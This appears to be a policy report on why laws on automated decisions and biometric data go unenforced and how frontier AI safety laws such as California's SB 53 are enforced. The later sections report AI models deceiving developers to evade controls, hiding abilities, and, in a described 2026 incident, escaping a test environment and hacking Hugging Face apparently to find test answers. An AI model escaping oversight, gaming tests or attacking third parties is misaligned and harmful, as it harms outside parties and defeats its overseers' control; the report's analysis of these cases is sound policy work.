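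Counting lawsuits can't show why people rarely sue, because it doesn't distinguish people who were wronged without knowing it from people who weren't wronged. Felstiner and colleagues described a similar problem with shipyard workers exposed to asbestos. Researchers must separate those who are ill without knowing it from those who are well, but asking about symptoms may change what the workers notice. Researchers who already know how common an injury is can calculate how many people are unaware of it. In Felstiner and colleagues' hypothetical example, radiation gives 30% of a population cancer and only 10% know they are ill, so another 20% must be ill without knowing it. Nobody knows how common unlawful automated decisions are, so the same calculation isn't possible for them.

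They also suggested looking for the injury directly, for example by reading loan contracts to find house buyers with unfair terms. Investigators did something similar with the lender Earnest and alleged breaches that its borrowers could hardly have detected. But authorities investigate lenders they already suspect, so the Earnest case is weak evidence about the average lender.

The rules on damages and standing are the best-supported causes, since court judgments establish them and their effect on a small claim is easy to calculate. The evidence that companies answer access requests incompletely is also fairly good. Three other causes are plausible but rest mainly on examples and reasoning: people don't notice automated decisions, companies escape the law through nominal human review, and settlements deter later claims.

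If a claim is worth €300 on average and costs €3,000 to bring, a sensible person will not sue, whether the company has wronged ten people or ten million. The lack of small individual claims is therefore almost no evidence of how many people are harmed or how often companies break the law.

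## Is vague wording the cause?

Vague wording explains some of the enforcement gap, but the remedy and who can enforce the law probably explain more. The ideal test would compare two laws that differ only in wording, but no such pair seems to exist. Illinois and Texas allow the reverse comparison, because both impose nearly the same specific duties on companies that collect biometric data, such as fingerprints, voiceprints and face scans, but give different people the power to enforce them. If clear wording were enough, both states' laws would have produced cases.

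### Illinois and Texas

Texas passed its law in 2001. According to the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2001), companies had to inform people before capturing a biometric identifier for a commercial purpose, get their consent, and limit whom they shared it with. Each violation could cost up to $25,000, and the attorney general could sue to collect it. (Many sources date the law to 2009, when Texas moved it to another part of its code.)

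Illinois followed in 2008. According to the law firm ZwillGen, both states require notice, consent, limits on disclosure, and destruction of the data within a set time. Winston & Strawn's *Texas AG Sues Facebook to Enforce Biometric Privacy Law* notes that Illinois requires a written release, while Texas accepts any form of consent. A breach of either law is usually easy to recognise, because it depends on whether the company asked before scanning someone's face.

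The remedies are very different. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *740 ILCS 14/20*, any "person aggrieved" can sue for $1,000 for a negligent breach or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or for actual losses if higher. Winners can also recover their lawyers' and experts' fees. In Texas only the attorney general can sue, and the penalty goes to the state.

In *VIDEO*, a post on Duane Morris's annual review of class actions, Maatman and Riley of the firm, which defends companies, count about two Illinois suits a year from 2008 to 2016, 362 in 2022, 417 in 2023 and 427 in 2024. Texas first sued under its law in February 2022, more than twenty years after passing it. By then, ZwillGen notes, some companies regarded the law as a "paper tiger".

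Not all Texas companies were complying in the meantime. In 2011 Facebook began running facial recognition on uploaded photos to suggest whom to tag. Illinois users sued as a class, and a court approved a $650 million settlement in 2021 (Lathan, 2024, *Mark Zuckerberg’s Meta must cough up a record $1.4 billion*). In 2022 Texas sued Facebook's owner, Meta, over the same feature, alleging that it had captured the facial geometry of millions of Texans without consent for more than a decade. In July 2024 Meta agreed to pay $1.4 billion over five years, while continuing to deny wrongdoing (JURIST, *Meta agrees to $1.4B settlement with Texas*, 2024).

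Texas has more than twice as many residents as Illinois, so the two Meta settlements are worth about the same per resident. One public suit can therefore recover as much per resident as a class action. But the Texas suit came later and was probably influenced by the class action. Winston & Strawn suggested at the time that the success of private plaintiffs in Illinois was spurring attorneys general to act.

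Google settled with Texas next, for $1.375 billion, in a deal announced in May 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *Google to Pay Texas $1.4 Billion to End Privacy Cases*, 2025). The deal also covers location tracking and private browsing, according to the law firm Bracewell (2025), so it is unknown how much of the money was for the biometric claims. Google had won lower-court rulings in both Texas cases a few months before it settled (Bloomberg Government, 2025). It has not publicly explained why it paid anyway, beyond saying that it wanted to put old claims behind it.

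Enforcement in Texas depends on the priorities of one elected official, the attorney general. Ken Paxton, who brought both suits, is about to leave office. Klibanoff, Runnels and colleagues (2026) report in *Paxton dropping suits as he prepares to leave office* that he has been dropping some cases and that the incoming attorney general, Nathan Johnson, intends to review the others. A 2023 Texas bill would have let affected individuals sue under the biometric law, but the statute still leaves enforcement to the attorney general.

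### What moved the numbers in Illinois

A second comparison is between different years in Illinois. The duties in its law have hardly changed since 2008, but the number of suits has ranged from about two a year to 427, so the wording of the duties didn't cause the variation.

Some of the growth must come from the spread of the technology, since few employers had fingerprint clocks in 2008. But changes in the remedy also mattered. In January 2019, in *Rosenbach v. Six Flags*, the Illinois Supreme Court held that people can sue as "aggrieved" even if the violation did them no other harm (Martin, *Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act Class Action to Proceed*). Filings had begun to rise in 2017, and they rose sharply in 2019. In February 2023 the same court gave people five years to sue and held that each scan without consent is a separate violation.

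The second of those 2023 rulings greatly increased the damages a company could owe. An employee who scans a fingerprint to clock in and out 250 days a year makes 2,500 scans in five years. At $1,000 per scan, that comes to $2.5 million, and a company with 200 such employees could in theory owe $500 million. In August 2024 the state amended the law so that each person can recover damages only once for the same kind of collection, which would reduce that company's total to $200,000.

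Filings fell to 150 in 2025, about 65% fewer than the year before. This is the cleanest evidence available on the question, because the state, the courts and the duties stayed the same and only the money at stake changed. Maatman and Riley think that plaintiffs' lawyers moved on to suits over website tracking, where a California law offers $5,000 per violation. Years of lawsuits may also have taught Illinois employers to use consent forms, which would be a more encouraging explanation.

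The fall may not last. *Illinois’ Newly Tamed Biometric Privacy Law Still Has Teeth* (Pierson) describes a new surge of class actions against companies including Microsoft and Walmart, even though a federal appeals court ruled in April 2026 that the one-recovery limit also applies to cases already pending (Charfoos, Reed and colleagues, 2026, *7th Circuit Confirms BIPA Amendment Has Retroactive Application*).

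The Illinois law was also almost unused for its first nine years. Although people could sue for fixed sums from the start, few cases came until lawyers took an interest and enough companies were collecting the data. A large number of suits also doesn't guarantee well-aimed enforcement. Maatman and Riley complain of template lawsuits that threaten to ruin businesses, and the law firm Perkins Coie notes that defendants have ranged from family shops to multinationals.

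### A precise rule without visible compliance

New York City's Local Law 144 is about as specific as an AI law gets. It requires employers that use a covered hiring tool to have it audited for bias and to notify applicants. Applicants cannot sue under it, but the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection can seek penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

For *Null Compliance*, 155 Cornell students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers in October and November 2023, a few months after the law took effect. Most of the employers came from lists of companies that had hired recent Cornell graduates. Students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages as a determined job applicant might. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers in case the search had missed something. They confirmed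 18 audits and 13 notices, and 11 employers had published both.

That is a low rate of visible compliance, but it doesn't show how many employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those reached by people, so two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The students also could not see notices that employers send only after someone applies.

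As written, the test is fairly specific, and a court with the employer's records could apply it. But the answer depends on how recruiters weigh a score, which only the employer knows. The word "solely" in Article 22 of the GDPR causes the same problem. Sharper wording would not help an outsider much in either case, because the outsider would still not know how the company makes its decisions internally.

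Employers also have a reason not to publish their audits. Local Law 144 does not forbid biased tools, but an audit showing a large gap between groups could help someone sue under discrimination law. Of the 386 ratios between groups' pass rates in the published audits, only nine fell below the four-fifths threshold. In interviews for a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market fail that threshold and that some clients had paid for an audit and then decided not to post it. The penalty for not publishing is at most $547,500 a year for one continuing violation, which could well be less than the cost of a discrimination case.

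In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city department enforcing the law reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential ones. When the auditors called the city's hotline to report hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

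All 32 companies had already published an audit, so the review did not cover the far larger group that had published nothing. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread breaches and that limited resources meant it had to rely on complaints. The lack of evidence is weak reassurance, because the department seldom looks for breaches nobody reports and its hotline was losing most of the auditors' test reports. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full, but declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding breaches without them.

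Vague wording may still partly explain why the department found one problem and the comptroller found 17. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Several of the comptroller's findings concerned the quality and methods of the audits, which take judgement to assess. Others concerned whether companies had posted the results properly, which takes much less judgement to check. The department had also not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, so it might have missed problems however the rules were worded.

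### Vague duties that regulators enforce

The GDPR's general principles require companies to process data lawfully, fairly and transparently, and to collect no more of it than they need. These principles are vague, yet breaches of them are the second most frequent ground for GDPR fines. CMS found that such breaches carry by far the highest average fine of its nine categories, and they account for four of the ten largest fines in its database up to March 2026.

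Some of the GDPR's most specific duties, such as appointing a data protection officer or signing a written agreement with a company that processes data on one's behalf, are at the other end of the CMS list. Authorities have issued very few fines for breaching them. If vague wording stopped regulators from acting, the ranking ought to be reversed.

There are three reasons to be careful with this evidence. Companies may obey the specific duties more often, as Kaplow's theory of rules would predict, leaving fewer violations to fine. A general principle can apply to almost any misconduct, so an authority may add it to a case that started with something else. CMS also has to put each fine in one category. It files Uber's €290 million fine under general principles, although the fine was for sending drivers' data to the US and the GDPR has detailed provisions on such transfers.

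The figures do show that a funded authority with powers of investigation can enforce a vague duty that sets no clear threshold. Broad wording may even help, as it helped Hungary's authority against Budapest Bank. A specific rule covers only what its drafters thought of, and legislators can add exemptions to it. Since January 2026, Texas's *Business and Commerce Code* has exempted biometric data used to train AI models from the state's biometric law, unless somebody uses the system to identify a particular person.

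Grouped by wording and enforcer, the laws look like this:

| | Individuals can sue for a fixed sum | Individuals and authorities can act, no fixed sum | A public authority alone can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rule** | Illinois biometric law: about 2 suits a year at first, 427 in 2024 | GDPR duties on officers and written agreements: very few fines | Texas biometric law: no suits for 20 years, then two settlements of about $1.4 billion each |
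| **Specific duty whose scope depends on hidden facts** | None | GDPR Article 22: few decisions, then the €825 million Uber fine | Local Law 144: one problem found in 32 companies |
| **Principle** | None | GDPR general principles: second most frequent ground for fines. US disparate impact: a handful of cases over algorithms, mostly settled | FTC Act, deception: most of the FTC's AI cases. FTC Act, unfairness: very few, one withdrawn |

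Every row with more than one entry contains both active and neglected laws, so wording alone does not explain which laws are used. The type of enforcer, shown in the columns, explains a little more, but Texas went from neglect to record settlements under the same enforcer once its attorney general decided to sue.

### What vagueness does explain

A vague duty makes the result of a case harder to predict, which matters to someone deciding whether to sue. Let *A* be the award, *F* the legal costs a winner can recover, *C* the cost of the case and *p* the chance of winning. If a claimant who loses does not have to pay the other side's costs, a claim is worth *p* × (*A* + *F*) − *C* on average. As an invented example, suppose *A* is $1,000, *C* is $3,000, and the chance of winning is 90% under a clear duty and 50% under a vague one.

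| | Clear duty (90%) | Vague duty (50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Winner recovers no costs | −$2,100 | −$2,500 |
| Winner recovers all costs | +$600 | −$1,000 |

The claim isn't worth bringing without recoverable costs, however clear the duty is. Once winners recover their costs, the claim breaks even at a 75% chance of winning, and clear wording can determine whether anyone sues. Making a duty clearer therefore does little for small claims if the remedy is poor. Illinois combined a clear duty, a fixed sum and recoverable fees, which may be why its law produced so many cases.

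Regulators respond to uncertainty as well, which is one reason the FTC has brought far more AI cases over deception than over unfairness.

The best evidence that vague wording holds back some claims comes from two court rulings that clarified it. After the SCHUFA ruling on credit scores, authorities acted against companies over automated refusals. After *Rosenbach* settled what "aggrieved" meant, filings in Illinois rose sharply.

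The effects differed greatly in size, however. SCHUFA led to a few known decisions by authorities, while *Rosenbach* was followed by hundreds of private suits. One likely reason is that Illinois claimants could collect $1,000 and people scored by SCHUFA could not. *Rosenbach* also did more than clarify the law, because it let people without any other injury collect the money. And since a court can't clarify a law until somebody brings a case, litigation is a slow way to fix vague wording in a law that few people use.

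### How much is left for wording

The evidence is strongest for the remedy as the cause, because of what happened in Illinois after 2024, and next strongest for the enforcer. Texas had clear duties and a $25,000 penalty for two decades before an official chose to enforce them. The evidence is not precise enough to put a percentage on either cause.

How easily people can detect a breach probably matters as much, but its effect is harder to isolate. Employees who scan a finger every morning know about the scan and whether they signed a form, while job applicants ranked by software usually don't know that it happened or how much it counted. A $1,000 award might therefore produce far fewer suits from applicants than it did from employees, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to copy the Illinois model. Local Law 144 doesn't show how much detection matters on its own, because it combines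 hidden breaches with a passive enforcer and no private suits.

These are only a few laws, and they differ in other ways. Texas and Illinois have different lawyers and politics, and European authorities follow different procedures from American courts. The most useful case missing from this comparison is a law that imposes a vague duty and lets individuals sue for a fixed sum. If people could claim $1,000 whenever a company used an "unfair" algorithm on them and they still didn't sue, wording would look much more important than it does now.

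## What do frontier AI safety laws require, and who may enforce them?

California, New York, Illinois and the EU have each passed a frontier AI safety law. The three state laws mainly require the largest developers to write down how they handle severe risks and then follow what they wrote. All four laws leave enforcement to public authorities. Unlike the Illinois biometric law, none of them offers an injured member of the public a fixed sum or their lawyers' fees.

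### The four laws side by side

California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to rewrite it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) dates the rewritten version to 27 March 2026. Illinois followed on 6 July with a law that Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes as modelled largely on the other two.

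The definitions in SB 53 (reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025) appear almost word for word in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. A frontier model is a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, including later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains one is a frontier developer, and a large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

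The state laws concern catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

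The EU's AI Act is broader than the American laws. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and the European Commission can designate models below that. Systemic risk includes large-scale harm to public health, security or fundamental rights, with no minimum number of victims. The classification doesn't depend on the developer's revenue.

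| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Covers** | Models above 10²⁶ operations; fuller duties above $500m revenue | Same | Same | Models presumed to pose systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, or designated |
| **Applies from** | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | 2 August 2025 (2027 for older models); fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
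| **Main duties** | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report with each new model; report incidents | Same, plus registration and a fee | Same as New York, plus a yearly independent audit | Test models; assess and mitigate systemic risk; report serious incidents; secure the model |
| **Deadline for reporting incidents** | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Same as New York | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice |
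| **Maximum penalty** | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |
| **Enforcer** | Attorney general | Attorney general, with a new office in the financial regulator | Attorney general | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| **Can someone harmed sue over a breach?** | Not for the penalty; no express ban on other claims | The act creates no such right | The act creates no such right | The act gives no right to damages |

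For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum fine is $600 million, while California's is $1 million per violation, or 0.005% of revenue. An attorney general could try to raise the total by counting each broken promise as a separate violation.

The state laws also impose some duties without setting a penalty for breaking them. A company with revenue below $500 million that trains a frontier model must still report critical safety incidents and publish basic facts about the model. But the clauses that set fines for those failures mention only large developers.

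### Rules: deadlines and documents

The reporting deadlines are rules, and so is the duty to publish a report no later than a model's release. Anyone can check whether the report exists and lists the languages the model supports.

The event that triggers the reporting deadline is harder to identify. Under the state laws, most kinds of critical safety incident require that somebody has already been hurt. For example, a developer has to report the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, only if the theft leads to death or bodily injury. The one exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". The developer's employees may be the only people who know this happened, and they also make the first judgement about whether the risk rose materially.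 So, as with New York City's hiring law, whether the duty applies depends on facts that outsiders may not know.

The state laws differ on when the reporting period begins. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. New York gives them 72 hours from when they know enough to reasonably believe one has occurred, so a company cannot gain time by prolonging its internal inquiry.

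### Principles: "assess and mitigate"

The EU's act relies most on principles. Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate that risk and to provide "adequate" cybersecurity. It doesn't specify how much risk may remain.

A voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, adds detail. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter promise to write a safety framework, decide in advance which levels of risk they will accept, and send the AI Office a report on each model before releasing it. The chapter also sets reporting deadlines by type of harm. Signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights, even if no one is injured.

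A developer that declines to sign the EU's code of practice, as Meta did in 2025, must still obey Article 55 of the AI Act and convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate. The Commission can demand documents, test the model, and order the developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the EU market. None of the state laws gives an official comparable powers over a model.

The state laws contain one important principle, a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The ban resembles the deception law that the FTC enforces, but it is not limited to statements likely to affect consumers' choices. A developer has a defence if its statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances.

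New York's legislature originally passed a much stronger principle, which would have forbidden large developers from deploying a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", but the rewritten act has no such ban.

### Duties that the company writes itself

Under the state laws, developers write most of the substance of their own duties. Each law lists the same ten topics for a safety framework, including how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, when it uses outside assessors, how it protects model weights, and how it manages risk from models that only its own staff use. The developer must publish its approach to each topic and comply with it. The maximum penalty for breaking the framework is the same as for not publishing one.

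An investigator can check whether a developer followed its own safety framework by comparing the framework with the company's records. Suppose the framework promises that an outside laboratory will spend three weeks testing each new model for help with biological weapons, and that the company will delay release if the model raises beginners' success at a laboratory task by more than 20%. To identify a breach, the investigator needs only the test dates, the result and the release date. Under a general duty to mitigate systemic risk, the investigator would need experts to argue that three weeks was too short or 20% too high, and the company would hire experts to disagree.

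The FTC used the same method when it held DoNotPay to its advertising claims. Unlike advertising claims, a framework is compulsory, so a large developer can't avoid the duty by staying silent.

A developer can still write very little in its framework, because SB 53 requires the framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each topic. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, notes that the bill sets no specific standards for these disclosures and only makes developers explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A developer might therefore cover outside assessment with one sentence promising to consult experts where appropriate, which would be a very hard promise to break.

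A developer can also change the text without anyone's approval, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. If a new model is about to cross a 20% threshold the company set, the company could raise the threshold to 30% first and explain why afterwards. Having to disclose the change may deter some companies. Developers may also redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe what they removed and keep the full version for five years.

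The laws give careful lawyers a reason to prefer vague promises, which are harder to break than specific ones. That reason is fairly weak for a company with billions in revenue, because fines are capped at $1 million per violation in California and at $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois. Such a company might worry more about bad publicity or a private suit that quotes its framework.

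New York and Illinois have tried to limit thin frameworks in different ways. New York requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic, which gives the attorney general some basis for arguing that a one-line answer does not comply. The financial regulator's new office can also write regulations. Illinois relies on auditors, who must have access to all materials reasonably necessary, including the unredacted framework. They report on whether the developer substantially complied and on its internal controls, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the company, but the company chooses and pays the auditor. The audit also checks the company against its own framework, so a weaker framework makes the audit less demanding.

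### Should regulation start with principles?

*From Principles to Rules*, by Schuett and colleagues, gives the main scholarly case for beginning with broad duties. It assumes that the risks are changing quickly and are poorly understood, that many safety practices are new, and that developers are best placed to improve those practices. If a regulator prescribed a detailed testing protocol now, companies might soon be running an obsolete test, and they could treat passing it as the end of their responsibility. A principle keeps them responsible for the result while methods improve.

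Schuett and colleagues expect requirements to become more specific as safety practices become established. A duty to make systems "safe and secure" might become a duty to test for dangerous capabilities using a named protocol. Some duties could become specific sooner than others, since incident reporting already has precise deadlines but there is no agreed measure of whether a model is safe enough to release.

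In New York, the new office can add reporting and publication requirements by regulation, and the EU can revise its Code of Practice. In California, almost any stricter rule will need a new statute. The legislature removed the attorney general's power to change by regulation which developers the bill covers, and the state's Department of Technology will instead recommend updates to the definitions each year.

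One group of critics thinks even principles go too far at this stage. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), written by John Bailey for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment with a dozen co-authors, supports a similar approach as a way to gather evidence. The report describes a dilemma in which early regulation may entrench bad policies and late regulation may leave people unprotected. SB 53 lets companies design their own practices while officials check what they claim, and the report lists how detailed frameworks should be among the choices California still has to make. (Two of its co-authors have since joined Anthropic and the California office that receives incident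 reports.)

Others object that vague duties are unfair to companies. Hochul complained that the first version of the RAISE Act would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The rewritten act is clearer, mainly because it requires less.

Supporters of specific duties can reply that there may not be time to wait for practices to mature. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047) would have required developers, before they began training a model, to be able to shut it down completely. That requirement is fairly specific and would not go out of date quickly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. Hartzog and colleagues, who oppose half measures on AI, would presumably regard a law based on disclosure as one.

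The third assumption looks the weakest. Developers know most about their models, but they also profit from releasing them, so they may not choose the precautions the public would want. Schuett and colleagues recommend close oversight from the start to address this. California adopted the flexible duties but not the independent audits included in an earlier draft, so it has followed only half of the recommendation.

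### How liability shrank

None of the three state laws lets an injured person collect its penalties. The New York and Illinois laws contain a statement that they create no private right of action. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that California's SB 53 has no such statement, although only the attorney general can seek its penalty. Employees who face retaliation for reporting dangers can sue under a separate part of the California law.

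Negotiation also narrowed what public authorities can do. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, a duty that claimants could have cited in their own negligence suits. SB 53 omits that duty and keeps only a preliminary remark that public safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care". According to the committee's analysis, the bill's maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million in 2025, and the definition of a reportable incident narrowed so that some categories cover only events that cause harm. Assessments of models in internal use became confidential summaries instead of public documents. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry and lists liability provisions among what the legislature traded away.

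New York's law went through a similar process. The version that the legislature first passed allowed penalties of up to $10 million, and $30 million for repeat violations. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) lists an annual independent audit among that version's requirements, but the final text doesn't require one. The first version would also have given the attorney general access to unredacted safety protocols. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that developers will instead report to the financial regulator's office, though the attorney general still brings the cases.

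In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive that would have given injured people easier access to evidence and relaxed what they had to prove about causation. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal.

People can also sue over some AI harms under older laws. All three state acts preserve existing rights and remedies, so families can still sue chatbot companies for negligence, and they could quote a company's framework to show which dangers it knew about. California's unfair competition law lets people who lost money through an unlawful business practice seek an injunction and repayment, and the state's courts have allowed such claims over breaches of statutes that individuals cannot enforce directly. Someone might try this with SB 53, but victims of a catastrophe would rarely have paid the developer any money that they could recover.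 In the EU, a revised Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and lets courts presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

### The federal effort to override the states

The federal government has tried for more than a year to stop states from regulating AI, but Congress has not passed a law that does so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, according to *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, by California state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53.

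President Trump then issued an executive order on 11 December 2025. It told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it cut off part of a federal broadband fund to states with "onerous" AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and in July the FTC proposed its policy statement on state laws that change AI outputs.

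None of these steps cancels a state statute. An executive order directs federal officials. Only an act of Congress, a regulation Congress authorised, or a court ruling that the state law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution can override state law. The Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI Act, but Colorado replaced the act before any court ruled on the department's argument.

The main bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, sponsored by Republican Jay Obernolte of California and Democrat Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered their first draft in June, which a safety group criticised for doing too little about advanced AI. The later bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. Those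 areas cover nearly everything in the California, New York and Illinois laws. The bill's effect could depend heavily on whether "new" includes duties that states have enacted but that have not yet begun, such as the Illinois audits. The bill would leave generally applicable law alone, so negligence and consumer-protection claims should survive.

On 19 November Trahan published a different plan, under which the federal law would be a minimum and states could keep stronger protections. Someone would then have to decide which law is stronger when, for example, one sets a shorter reporting deadline and the other requires audits. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks a federal standard is possible but does not expect the differences between states to disappear.

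The states have prepared for a federal standard. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and the state can accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting duty in place of its own. Illinois would accept a federal regime in place of its whole act, but only if that regime also requires comparable independent audits.

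## Will frontier safety duties go unenforced too?

Some frontier safety duties will probably go unenforced. Duties to publish documents look fairly likely to be enforced, because anyone can see when a developer has failed to publish one. Duties that depend on what a developer knows about its own models look much less likely to be. SB 53, California's frontier AI law, has applied since January 2026, but no penalty under it seems to have become public by early December. California sued OpenAI in November over a cyberattack by the company's own models, but under older and broader laws.

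### Which obstacles carry over

Job applicants often don't know that software rejected them, but frontier developers are easier to watch because there are few of them and they publicize their models. Within about a week of OpenAI releasing a coding model in February 2026, a watchdog group accused the company of breaking SB 53.

Events inside a developer are harder to see, sometimes even for the developer. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and OpenAI says it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it. California's reporting deadline runs from discovery, so a company that monitors its models badly gets more time to report.

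The lack of a claimant is a bigger problem for frontier safety duties than for the older laws. An applicant wrongly rejected by software has lost a chance of a job. If a developer skips a safety test and nothing goes wrong, nobody has lost anything, and after *TransUnion* a US federal court won't award damages for the risk alone. If, hypothetically, one skipped test in a thousand led to a disaster, an enforcer that waited for victims would miss the other 999 breaches and learn of that one only after the harm was done.

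As with hiring tools, the company holds the evidence. Public authorities can demand it, but they may not get much. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). No court has tested that allegation yet. Outside investigators got access, but on OpenAI's terms. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the research groups METR and Redwood Research looked at 18 days of activity and agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how it had responded.

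Legal costs rarely stop a state from suing, but the penalty has to be large enough to change what a developer does. SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million, which even the smallest company subject to it takes in in under 18 hours. The EU's maximum is about 11 days' revenue for a company of any size.

Safety measures can cost far more than California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. In August OpenAI said that its new security controls had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". If, hypothetically, a safeguard costs $20 million and a company that skips it has a 10% chance of being penalized, the state would have to count 200 violations for the expected penalty to match the saving. Nobody yet knows how a court would count violations.

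Arbitration clauses block many private claims in the US, but they don't bind a state. Vague wording can still make enforcement harder, because under the state laws the company itself writes much of the text that sets out its duties.

### The Midas Project's complaint

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, said was the first model to reach the "high" risk level for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework. At that level, the framework calls for special safeguards against a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these safeguards, which would breach California's SB 53.

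OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, though it admitted the wording was "ambiguous". In the safety report it published with GPT-5.3-Codex, it said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed this model lacked that ability, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

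The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating, and no outcome seems to have become public since. The office may have rejected the complaint, may still be working on it, or may never have opened a case. The Midas Project can't force an answer. The person SCHUFA had scored could challenge the German regulator's inaction in court, but SB 53 gives complainants no such right.

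The dispute also weakens the case for letting companies write their own duties. An investigator would have to settle what OpenAI's framework meant, and then whether the model had an ability that OpenAI itself could not measure directly, before comparing the framework with the company's records. A prosecutor might reasonably decide that a $1 million penalty didn't justify arguing over these questions.

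Outsiders at least noticed the problem quickly, and OpenAI had to defend its reading in public. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little.

### Why the Hugging Face attack was not reportable

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack, with their usual safety restrictions reduced or switched off. The models escaped the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently looking for the answers to the test. SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of critical safety incident, and the attack nearly fit the definitions of two.

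| What SB 53 makes reportable | What happened | Reportable? |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury | No known theft of OpenAI's weights and no injuries | No |
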